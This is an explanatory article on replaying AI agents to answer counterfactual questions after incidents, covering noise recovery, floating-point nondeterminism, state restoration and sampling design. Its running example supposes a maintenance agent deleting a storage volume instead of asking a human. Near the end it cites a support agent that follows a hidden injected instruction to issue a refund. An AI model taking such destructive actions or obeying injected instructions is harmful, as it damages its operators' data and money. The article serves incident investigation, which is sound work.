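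These results show that reusing the noise preserves much of the original text. They don't test whether the counterfactual text is correct, because no independent record exists of what the model would have written. If the software that produced the original used the fixed-order sampler, the less similar text is the correct one. Edit distance is also a poor measure of changes in what an agent does, because two logs can match in 99 percent of their tokens and still differ in whether the agent chose "delete" or "ask".

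In a third experiment, the models invented census records for fictional people. Chatzi and colleagues changed the sex or race in a record and regenerated the fields that came after it. With Llama 3, most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing the medians would not have revealed this.

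### When nobody saved the noise

Most logs contain the text but not the state of the random number generator. Without that state, an investigator can work backwards from the text to the noise with a procedure that Ravfogel and colleagues call hindsight Gumbel sampling. She first runs the original model on the original text to get the logits ℓ_k at each position, and then takes three steps at each one.

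1. Draw a total score for the token that the model actually chose, from a Gumbel distribution centred on log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k).
2. Draw a total score for every other token k from a Gumbel distribution centred on ℓ_k, keeping only values below the winner's score.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total score. What remains is its noise.

The race from the previous section shows why this works. Option k finishes at time E_k / p_k, and the first to finish wins. The winning time is exponentially distributed with mean 1, whichever option wins. The other options are still running at that moment, and exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the remaining time of each is a new exponential draw.

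Suppose again that the maintenance agent had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "delete", "ask" and "skip", and that it asked. The investigator draws a winning time of 1 for "ask", and then finishing times of 1.8 for "delete" and 2 for "skip". Multiplying each time by its action's probability gives noise of 0.3 for "ask", 0.9 for "delete" and 0.4 for "skip". The previous section's example used these values, and with them the agent would have skipped the volume in the altered context. But "skip" could also have finished at 4 in the original race. Its noise would then be 0.8, and the agent would still have asked in the altered context.

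Both sets of noise fit the log, because the log records only which token won, not by how much. The result is a distribution over counterfactual texts. If the investigator repeats the draw many times, the agent asks in about 77 percent of the draws, the 10/13 from the previous section. For a longer output, each full set of noise gives one complete text, and she can count how many of those texts contain a deletion. If a random number generator produced the original noise, only one of these texts is what the agent would have written, and she doesn't know which.

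With the original context, the recovered noise always reproduces the original text, because the procedure keeps only noise that does so. Reproducing the text is therefore no evidence that the recovered noise matches the numbers the software actually drew.

If the altered text runs longer than the original, she has to use fresh noise for the extra tokens, since the original text contains no evidence about the noise at those positions. A saved generator state would be better here too, because it determines the random numbers that would have come next. She also needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, which usually means having the weights.

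The method assumes that the original sampler was Gumbel-max. Ravfogel and colleagues defend this choice with a theorem about mechanisms that add independent noise from one common distribution to each option's logit and pick the largest sum. With more than two options, such a mechanism matches a language model's probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel. They borrow this kind of mechanism from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of human choice, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms are possible. For a deployed agent, the sampling code shows which mechanism was used. If the code used inverse-CDF sampling, the investigator can infer the noise even more easily, by drawing a number from the chosen token's segment of the line. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the sampling in their own experiments only as "multinomial", which does not identify the mechanism.

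### What recovered noise has revealed about edited models

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to ask what a model would have written if someone had modified it. Their modifications included editing a single fact in the weights, steering the network's internal activity toward honesty or text about women, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For each pair of original and modified models, they gave the original the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let it write up to 25 more tokens, and inferred the noise. They used that noise to generate the modified model's version. Since the recovered noise reproduces the original sentence when the model is unchanged, every difference comes from the modification.

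None of these modifications left unrelated sentences unchanged, as a narrow modification should. The most precise were two factual edits to GPT2-XL, an older model. One changed the Louvre's location to Rome and the other changed koalas' habitat to New Zealand, and each altered unrelated sentences by an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent. Instruction tuning changed the text's description of an Egyptian athlete from weightlifter to squash player.

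Ravfogel and colleagues also collected 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model would have mentioned Rome in 54.6 percent of them and Paris in the rest. Other details changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use hindsight sampling to rewrite student essays to earn a different score while staying close to the student's own wording. They infer the noise that would have made a language model write the original essay, then reuse it with a prompt that asks for the new score. They multiply the noise by a number β to control how similar the rewrite is to the original. Four teachers each compared the same 50 pairs of rewrites, with one rewrite in each pair produced by this method and the other by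 a prompt that asked for minimal edits. When the teachers saw a difference in similarity, they judged this method's version closer to the original 62 percent of the time.

This is a useful writing tool, but it doesn't show what the student would have written, because no language model wrote the essays. McNichols and colleagues describe their results as counterfactuals under a stand-in model of the writing process. When they infer the noise, they take a shortcut by requiring the chosen token's total score to exceed the highest logit, which excludes cases where the most likely token lost because its noise was low. They also multiply the noise by β, which has the same effect as changing the temperature to β, so their re-runs change the sampler's settings as well as the prompt. An investigator who wants to know what an agent would have done needs to use the agent's own model, infer the noise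 without this shortcut, and keep the sampler's settings fixed.

### Which noise belongs to which choice

"The same noise" is ambiguous when the altered text has a different length, and a seed alone doesn't resolve this. Suppose the agent wrote six tokens, and an engineer edits the fifth, feeds the first five back in as input, and restarts the random number generator from its original seed. The generator starts its sequence over, so the sixth token is sampled with the noise originally used for the first. This is why Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's state for every position.

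Their formula gives the first token after an edited passage the noise of the token that originally followed the passage, even if the passage is now longer or shorter. This fits the result for "trusty", where deleting a word left the story almost intact. But if the regenerated text later uses two tokens where the original used one, every token after that gets the noise originally used for the next one. The noise that helped to select a verb may now apply to a comma, and from then on the re-run behaves much as if the noise were fresh.

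Noise can depend on the preceding tokens instead of on position. Some developers watermark their models' text by leaving a hidden statistical pattern that they can later detect. In some of these schemes, the software computes the noise from the last few tokens and a secret key, so changing those tokens changes the noise.

Suppose the maintenance agent writes "The volume looks unused so delete", where each word is one token and the options for the last word are "delete" and "ask". With two options, Gumbel-max sampling amounts to comparing one random number with the probability of "delete" and choosing "delete" if the number is lower. One version of the software uses the nth random number for the nth word, and another computes the number from the previous two words. In the actual case, both use 0.45 for the last word. Assume that the model is practically certain of the earlier words unless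 someone changes them.

| Text before the last word | Probability of "delete" | Noise by position | Noise from the last two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume looks unused so | 0.6 | 0.45: delete | 0.45: delete |
| The volume looks unused but | 0.5 | 0.45: delete | 0.80: ask |
| The volume looks quite unused so | 0.6 | 0.70: ask | 0.45: delete |

Replacing "so" with "but" leaves the last choice in sixth place, so the position-based version still uses 0.45 and deletes. The other version computes a new number from "unused but" and asks. If the agent had instead added the word "quite", the results would be reversed. The position-based version would use the seventh number because the last choice would move to seventh place, while the other version would keep the same number because the last two words would still be "unused so".

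The right answer comes from whichever version the company was running. In the last row, it also depends on how we suppose "quite" got into the text. If the agent had written it, the generator would have used a draw on it. If an engineer had inserted it by hand, the generator would not have used a draw, so under Chatzi and colleagues' formula the last choice would keep the sixth number and the agent would have deleted the volume.

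The watermarked version resembles the two-number program from the first section, which used one number if there was a warning and another if there was not. The secret key in effect defines a table with a separate number for every possible pair of words, so a changed context leads to a different entry. The counterfactual still has a definite answer, which anyone with the key can compute. Without the key, an investigator considering the "but" version can say only that the agent would have deleted with probability 0.5, as in a run with fresh noise.

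Developers can also deliberately reuse noise across contexts. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) proposes sharing noise between a model's answers to similar questions, so that the answers contradict each other less often. This doesn't change the probabilities of each answer on its own. If a company ran its agent this way, the counterfactual assumption that two different prompts get the same noise would be true of the product.

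### Holding the meaning fixed instead

Even when an investigator matches the noise correctly, the result can seem irrelevant. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had instead met a lion, and option 2 had been to face the animal, replaying the tokens with the same noise would favour "2" again, even though the choice would now be reckless rather than cautious.

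The effect can be extreme. Suppose the maintenance agent chooses from a numbered menu: 1 for delete, 2 for ask and 3 for skip, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It chooses 2. Then suppose we swap the first two items, so that 1 means ask and 2 means delete, without changing how likely the agent is to take each action. The probability of the token "2" rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and no other token's probability rises. By counterfactual stability, a Gumbel-max sampler with the same noise would certainly have chosen "2" again, so the agent would have deleted the volume instead of asking a human.

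Counterfactuals generated with Gumbel-max sampling always make the observed token more likely. Pona and colleagues say this of all token-level counterfactuals, but the fixed-order sampler in the previous section's example lowered the probability of "ask" from 0.3 to 0. Their broader complaint does apply to any sampler, because samplers operate on tokens without regard to their meaning.

Their alternative describes each action with a label that stays meaningful across situations, such as "cautious" or "courageous". The label depends on both the action and the situation, so the action "2" can be cautious with the bear and courageous with the lion. The method has three steps.

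1. Infer the noise behind the observed label, ignoring which token the agent chose.
2. Use that noise to work out the probability of each label in the new situation.
3. Turn the label back into an action. If the label is "cautious", for example, choose among the cautious actions in proportion to their ordinary probabilities.

This requires only samples from the model, not its weights. It also works for menus of different lengths, where token-level replay is harder because an option that wasn't on the original menu has no recorded noise. The labels can come from people who know the subject or from another language model that sorts the outputs into groups.

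Pona and colleagues compared their method with Ravfogel and colleagues' token-level method in two text-generation tests. In one, they steered a model toward writing about women and had it complete biographies. In the other, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from Reddit comments. They counted how often the most probable label in the counterfactual differed from the original label.

| Test | Labels | Abstract method | Token-level method |
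|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Profession | 4% | 40% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Groups found by a language model | 12% | 38% |
| Reddit comments, GPT2-XL | Emotion | 2% | 32% |
| Reddit comments, GPT2-XL | Groups found by a language model | 27% | 54% |
| Reddit comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotion | 5% | 37% |
| Reddit comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Groups found by a language model | 41% | 67% |

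The abstract method preserves the label far more often, but it is designed to do that, so the figures don't show that its counterfactuals are closer to the truth. In one example, the original biography was about a journalist, the token-level version was about an attorney, and the abstract version was about a journalist. If the steered model would have written about an attorney, then the abstract version hides a side effect of the steering, the kind of effect Ravfogel and colleagues were looking for.

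The method also brings back the kind of modelling choice that replay was supposed to remove. Suppose the maintenance agent deleted the volume when there was no warning, and we want to know what it would have done if there had been one. If we label actions as "destructive" or "harmless", the deletion was destructive, and the method makes another deletion more likely. If we label them as "obeys its instructions" or "disobeys", the deletion broke no instruction, and the method makes it more likely that the agent would have obeyed the warning and asked. The weights, the log and the random numbers are the same under both sets of labels, and nothing in them favours either set. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can be difficult to define.

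Besides choosing the labels, researchers must decide how noise links a label in one situation to a label in another. In Pona and colleagues' text-adventure test, fixed annotations determine whether each action counts as, say, physically harmful. The label then has no noise of its own, and their equations, taken literally, carry nothing over from the observed action and give the ordinary fresh-noise probabilities. The carry-over they report in this test must therefore come from a further assumption about how the labels arise.

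These choices are reasonable when the question is about something other than the software. Researchers who use language models to simulate people may want to know what a cautious person would do about a lion, not which digit the sampler would pick. A company might ask whether its agent tends to be careful across many situations. But after an incident, people usually want to know what this particular agent would have done, and the method is designed to bypass the mechanism that would have determined that.

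An investigator can still use meaningful categories without replacing the mechanism if she replays the agent token by token and only then sorts the results by whether the agent deleted the volume, skipped it or asked. Her categories affect how she describes the outcome, but not what the agent does in the re-run.

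## Whether a re-run reproduces the original

Re-running an agent with a warning added is informative only if a re-run without the warning does what the agent originally did. Suppose engineers restore the maintenance agent to the moment before it found the storage volume, with the same context, the same random numbers and no warning, and this time it asks a human instead of deleting the volume. Something other than the warning has changed its choice, so if they then add the warning and the agent asks again, they can't conclude that the warning made it ask.

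A re-run often differs from the original, even when the weights, context and random numbers are all the same. Some differences come from the arithmetic inside the network, and others from the tools and files the agent uses.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions only approximately. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the computer can store only 1250.

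Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits again, adding 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. In ordinary arithmetic (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), a property called associativity, but floating-point addition doesn't have it. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders, it got 102 different totals.

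A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Many servers use the BF16 format, which stores only 7 binary digits after the leading 1, compared with 23 in the larger FP32 format.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes changes in the order of additions between runs to how a graphics chip schedules the many threads it runs at once. This explanation is common, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not what happens when a model writes text. The programs that run on the chip, called kernels, almost always combine their partial sums in a fixed order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time.

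Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to the size of the batch, the group of requests from many users that a server handles together. If the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole list of numbers. If the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each list among several cores and then adds up their subtotals. The grouping, and therefore the rounding, of the same list depends on how many other requests arrive at the time.

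This disagreement matters for counterfactuals. If the result depended on which thread finished first, it would depend on tiny differences in timing that nobody records. If it depends on the batch, the computation is still a deterministic function of its inputs, which include other users' requests.

### From one token to a different run

To see how much the batch matters, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the sampler made no random draws. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City".

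Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical.

A rounding difference changes the text when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues describe a case where the same model answered the same question on two set-ups. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. On the other, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. After that token, each answer continued from different text, so the two could differ further.

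Saving the random numbers doesn't prevent this. Suppose rounding moves the probability of "delete" from 0.600 to 0.601. The single-threshold program, which deletes if its random number is below the probability, will choose differently only if the number fell between those two values, which happens one time in a thousand. But if an agent writes 5,000 tokens and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, the probability that at least one changes is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99 percent. Most of these changes will be harmless, such as "this volume" for "the volume", but the altered endings of Captain Lyra's story suggest that some will not be.

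Yuan and colleagues measured the effect in four models at temperature 0, across 12 set-ups that varied the type of Nvidia chip (two types), the number of chips (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for its accuracy in BF16 and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answers.

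The accuracy figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the test has only 30 problems and each one moves the score by 3.3 points. But on a larger collection of mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of this model's answers diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Models that don't reason at length varied less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on the AIME problems. Reasoning models write far more tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens in these models are often almost equally probable. An agent that reasons at length before it acts is probably also harder to reproduce.

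FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but does the arithmetic in FP32. It kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

### The price of repeatable arithmetic

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal settings, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang, another open-source engine, by 34 percent on average, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

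Requiring repeatable output also slows other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needs it forces the whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut the server's throughput by 56 percent. The paper suggests this may be why companies have largely kept deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

More recent designs add much less delay. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observe that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order once the software has selected them, so the batch affects their results only by changing which kernel is selected. Before the server starts, their system fixes the few values that the selection depends on. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the engines' standard settings, while the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. In a test with random sampling, all 512 seeded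 runs replayed bit for bit in different batches, on each of three models. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so that the model always receives them in a repeatable shape.

But an investigator can't assume that the server in her case used any of this. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature is still in beta, and operators have to turn it on. A deterministic mode may also fail in some cases. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with seeded sampling. When they added one request that used top-p truncation or temperature 0 to the same batch, the seeded output changed in all 20 tests.

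Moving to different hardware can change the results too. Xin and colleagues guarantee matching output only for the same model on the same deployment, including the same engine version, chip type and number of chips sharing the work. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that existing batch-invariant kernels depend on the chip's architecture, and proposes kernels that use only standardised operations so that different chips give identical results. Without kernels like these, a company that has replaced its servers since the incident may be unable to repeat the original arithmetic.

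None of these methods works retroactively. If the maintenance agent originally ran in BF16 on an ordinary server and an engineer switches to FP32 or turns on a deterministic mode, her re-runs will agree with one another. But they may all differ from the original, because they round differently or add numbers in a different order.

### Other customers' requests as an input

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

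y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, D the deployment, T the settings fixed in advance, and B the state of the batch. B covers the other requests, this request's place among them, and how much of its prompt the server had already processed and stored. The server is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y.

This complicates the definition of a policy as a function from what the agent sees, plus noise, to what it does. The maintenance agent doesn't see other customers' requests, and they don't come from its random number generator. They come from people and programs outside the policy, which would normally make them part of the environment. But the environment is supposed to respond to the agent's actions, and these requests affect the calculation that produces the action. On an ordinary server, the equation for the agent's action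 therefore needs another term:

A = f(W, U_A, B).

There is still a definite answer to whether the agent would have deleted the volume if the warning had been present. As Thinking Machines Lab notes, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will always give the same outputs. The batch looks random only to a user who can't see it. If nobody recorded the batch, the answer can't be recovered unless the server was built so that the batch made no difference.

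Holding B fixed is also harder than holding the random numbers fixed. The warning makes the prompt longer. If the agent then writes a longer answer, its request stays on the server longer and shares later batches with different requests. An exact answer would have to account for how the server would have scheduled all the requests. Because the scheduler is a program, an engineer who knew when every request arrived could, in principle, work out the schedule. But some of those requests came from other agents, whose next request depends on the answer to their last one, and a change in the batch could have altered those answers too.

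For most operations, an investigator would need only the number and length of the other requests, because these determine how the sums are grouped. But Xin and colleagues mention servers that use FP8, an even more compact number format, and calculate one scaling factor from the values of the whole batch. To repeat that calculation, she would also need the text that other customers sent, which the company may have no right to keep.

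A replay can differ from the original even on a server with no other users. A model reads a prompt in large blocks but writes its output one token at a time, and Xin and colleagues note that the two methods group the sums differently. Suppose the maintenance agent wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before the deletion. An engineer who restarts it at that point feeds those tokens back in as part of the prompt, so the network processes them in blocks instead of one at a time. On ordinary software, this may be enough to change a close choice. To avoid this, she can regenerate the whole output from the beginning, or the company can use kernels that give the same result either way.

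Rounding differences may seldom change the outcome. When Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a model on an ordinary SGLang server at three levels of load, the text of the answer changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5 percent. The maintenance agent would probably delete the volume despite a few rounding differences, though nobody can be sure in a particular case. Rounding matters even less to interventional questions. When Yuan and colleagues sampled with fresh noise and averaged over several runs, the standard deviation of accuracy between set-ups on the larger mathematics collection was only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in BF16.

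### Restoring an agent that uses tools

Repeating the network's arithmetic is enough for a chatbot that only writes text. An agent also reads files, calls services and runs programs, and what it finds there becomes part of its context. To put an agent back where it was, engineers need to restore:

- the weights, in the number format that the server used, along with the sampler, the engine and the type of chip;
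- the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and the descriptions of the tools;
- the history, exactly as the network received it;
- files, databases and other stored data;
- process state, meaning whatever the running programs held in memory, such as open connections and login sessions;
- the time on the clock;
- the position of every stream of random numbers, including those that the tools use.

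The transcript that a person reads may not be the text that the network received. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its hosted agent sessions now shorten long contexts in the background by default, and that developers can have the system remind the model of the current time. If the shortening happens while the agent is working, the history that the network receives for a given decision may depend on how quickly the shortened version was ready.

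Random streams are easy to miss, and even a careful check can fail to detect that one is missing. Egor Pakhomov and Erik Nijkamp demonstrate this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a test environment in which tools randomly fail either 5 or 20 percent of the time. They saved 24 states partway through a task, restored each one five times, and used a digital fingerprint to confirm that the copies were identical. They started every copy with the same random seed as the live run.

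The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had already used some of its random numbers. The restored copies started again from the beginning of the sequence, so different tool calls failed. Because all five copies restarted from the same point, comparing them with one another did not reveal the error.

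When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the random number sequence, every difference disappeared. Rebuilding the state by repeating all the recorded steps from the start also worked, because the repeated steps used up the same random numbers. Their fingerprint had caught all 45 small changes they deliberately made to saved data, but it couldn't detect changes in anything the snapshot left out.

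A fixed script, not a language model, made the tool calls in this experiment. It retried each call until it succeeded, so the final grade was the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that they haven't measured whether such differences would change a model's behaviour. They probably sometimes would, because a failed call puts an error message into the model's context. If a request for the volume's usage record fails, the maintenance agent may try again, ask someone, or conclude that no record exists and delete the volume.

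Researchers should compare the restored agent with the original run, not just with other restored copies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often an unedited re-run matches the original before drawing conclusions from edited re-runs. They found no earlier study of agent failures that reported this.

### How much has to match

A re-run can match the original in some respects and differ in others. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) examined how much the choice of check matters. Liu and Lu took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps such as a phone, a music service and a payment service. The agent, which used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, had acted by writing short pieces of code. Liu and Lu re-ran the recorded code without calling any model, so their study also tests the environment and not the policy.

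Each run was replayed in two ways. One used the declared settings, including the random seed. The other also reset the random number generator to that seed before every step. A replay counted as faithful only if it matched the archive on the chosen checks in two separate attempts.

| What had to match | Faithful with declared settings | Faithful with the generator reset | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
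| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 | The code printed the same text at every step and left the same data behind |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 | The run left the same data behind, but may have printed different text on the way |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 | The run failed the task again and passed the same number of tests |

Resetting the generator made 26 more runs count as faithful under the strictest check. When the check ignored printed text, the difference fell to 4 runs. Most of the rejected replays ended with the right data but had printed different expiry details for login tokens, the temporary codes that prove a user has logged in. One run was too slow to finish under either method, so its result is unknown.

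An investigator replaying recorded code can often ignore the printed text, since the code runs the same way whatever appears on the screen. But a live agent reads the screen, and Liu and Lu warn that it could react to a changed observation. Even an irrelevant change in an expiry time alters the context and can change the agent's choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely. An investigator who wants to replay the maintenance agent itself therefore needs the strictest check.

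The remaining gap of 4 comes from real differences in the stored data. In those runs, both methods printed the right text and reached the right verdict, but the declared settings left different contents in the phone app's database, including different password-reset codes. These differences didn't affect the verdict because AppWorld's grader checks whether the task was done, not every stored value.

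Two copies can pass all three checks and still differ in ways that affect later results. In one run, both methods passed, and all the database tables matched. Liu and Lu then made the same request for a password-reset code in both copies. The replies were the same, but the databases held different codes because the two random number generators had reached different positions. When Liu and Lu set both generators to the same new seed before the request, the difference disappeared.

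Login tokens produced a more serious difference in the same run. The 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens with declared settings, but only one token when the generator was reset each time. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out of the current session and then tried to create a playlist using the first token. In the copy with 20 tokens, the first token still worked and created the playlist. In the other copy, logging out had cancelled the only token, so the request failed. The list of cancelled tokens was in the program's memory, so comparing the databases could not reveal it.

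This is a particular problem for counterfactuals, because a different choice can lead the agent to parts of the system that the original run never touched. Suppose the maintenance agent deleted the volume without sending any messages. A replay could reproduce this even if the login for the messaging service had expired in the restored copy. When the engineers re-run the agent with the warning added, it tries to ask a human, but the message fails and it deletes the volume. The engineers might then wrongly conclude that the warning would have made no difference.

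It remains unclear how common such hidden differences are. Liu and Lu studied one old version of AppWorld and chose some cases because they would be instructive. A smaller check of 12 runs in a different test environment found no discrepancies.

Resetting the generator before every step fits the archive better than the declared settings do, which suggests that the original software did something with a similar effect. But Liu and Lu couldn't identify exactly what it did, and they don't claim that resetting the generator this way is the right way to restore an agent. The record of a real incident may lack the same information.

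### Hosted models and retired models

Everything so far assumes access to the server. Many companies build their agents on a model another company hosts, and can only send it text and receive text. They can save their own prompts, files and tool results, but they don't have the weights, the batch, or the random numbers the sampler drew.

To test exact replay, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent three requests again to a hosted model with the same text and seed. They compared four pairs of answers, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. The hosted sample is tiny, and they couldn't rule out that the service had ignored the seed.

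In guidance that dates from 2023, OpenAI says it tries to make outputs repeatable when a request includes a seed, but doesn't guarantee it. Its responses can include a fingerprint that shows when the server's configuration has changed, which may happen a few times a year. Even when the seed and fingerprint match, OpenAI expects outputs to be only "mostly" identical. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that variation is still not uncommon in that case and tends to increase when the request allows a longer response.

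Outsiders may also be losing some of the controls they had. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that one of the company's interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and that the newer one doesn't offer it. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the settings for temperature, top-p and top-k. A customer therefore can't remove the sampler's randomness by setting the temperature to 0.

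Watermarks add another obstacle. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 state that text from three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, carries a watermark on certain platforms. If the watermark relies on a secret key, an outsider can't recompute the noise. Text from another of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may lack the watermark if the request changes the temperature. A customer who changes the temperature to make her tests more repeatable might then test a different sampling method from the one used in the incident.

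An outsider can still send the saved context many times, with and without the warning, and compare how often the agent deletes the volume. This comparison answers only the interventional question, and if the provider has changed the model since the incident, the answer applies to a different model.

Even this becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model, unless the provider keeps the weights and agrees to run them. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That commitment doesn't by itself entitle a customer or a court to use the weights. A company that runs its agent on an open-weight model can keep its own copy, so it doesn't need such a commitment.

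Stored weights are enough to measure, years later, how strongly the model responds to a warning, since small rounding differences hardly affect the averages. To repeat one particular decision, whoever keeps the weights would also need the original serving software in working order and the same type of chip. They would need a record of the batch too, unless the original server's output didn't depend on it.

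## Re-running with the same randomness or with fresh randomness

Engineers who can restore the maintenance agent exactly must still choose which random numbers to give it. If they add the warning and reuse the recorded numbers, they learn what the agent would have done in that run. To learn what it tends to do when it sees the warning, they can run it many times with new numbers. The two answers can differ widely, especially when the incident was rare, though people often treat the questions as one.

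### A rare deletion

Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 1.0 percent of runs without the warning and in 0.9 percent of runs with it. During the incident, the agent received no warning and deleted the volume. Would the warning have prevented the deletion?

If the software compares a single random number with the deletion probability, the number must have been below 0.010. The warning would have made a difference only if the number was between 0.009 and 0.010, so it would have prevented one deletion in ten. If the software uses unrelated numbers in the two contexts, the agent would have had a 99.1 percent chance of leaving the volume alone, as in any fresh run with the warning.

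| Per 100,000 runs | Deletes either way | Deletes only without the warning | Deletes only with the warning | Never deletes | Deletions the warning would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices move together | 900 | 100 | 0 | 99,000 | 10% |
| Independent noise | 9 | 991 | 891 | 98,109 | 99.1% |

Either way, the agent deletes 1,000 times without the warning and 900 times with it. With independent noise, the warning prevents 991 deletions but causes 891 in runs that would have been harmless without it. The warning's meaning has almost nothing to do with either effect, since a blank line that left the probability at 1.0 percent would have prevented 99 percent of the deletions in the same sense.

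Both designs exist. Gumbel-max sampling makes choices between two options move together, while a watermark that depends on the preceding words can make the noise independent. A company told only the 99.1 percent figure may think it has found a fix. A company told only that the rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point may tell its customers that the warning would have made no difference to them. That claim is almost certainly false if the noise was independent.

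Fresh-noise re-runs can also mislead an engineer who makes only a few of them. If she adds the warning and runs the agent once, it will almost certainly behave well, but it would almost certainly have behaved well without the warning too. She needs control runs in which only the noise changes. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of bad behavior from 1.0 to 0.9 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, she would need about 150,000 runs with the warning and as many without.

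She can reduce this by giving both runs in each pair the same random number, a technique statisticians call common random numbers. If the software compares that number with the deletion probability, the two runs differ only when the number falls between 0.009 and 0.010, and always in the same direction. About 8,000 pairs would then be enough.

### Finding the step that mattered

A real agent takes many steps, and after a failure its developers want to know which one was responsible. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent issues the refund, which it decided to do one step earlier. Developers can ask another language model to read the log and name the responsible step, but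 the best accuracy on a benchmark called Who&When was about 14 percent.

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, intervenes in the run instead. In addition to the four operations listed in the first section, it offers resampling, which keeps everything before a chosen step and has the same policy choose again at that step. Only the noise changes, so resampling measures how much the outcome depended on luck from that point on. The software repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run's outcome.

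When an engineer resamples one step, the agent also has to make all its later choices again, which makes it hard to tell how much that step mattered. Suppose the maintenance agent lists the volumes, decides what to do with the unused one, and then sends a command. It decides to delete the volume 60 percent of the time, and it always carries out its decision. If the engineer resamples only the command after a decision to delete, the agent deletes the volume every time. If she resamples the decision, it deletes the volume 60 percent of the time. Resampling the listing gives the same 60 percent, because the agent then makes a new decision, so the harmless listing seems to matter as much as the decision.

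Shah's remedy is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically detectable effect. In this example, that step is the decision. The rule is sensible, but its result can depend on the number of runs. If the agent changed its mind while writing the command in 2 percent of cases, this might go undetected in a few dozen runs, and the rule would select the decision, whereas with a few thousand runs the effect would be detected and the rule would select the command.

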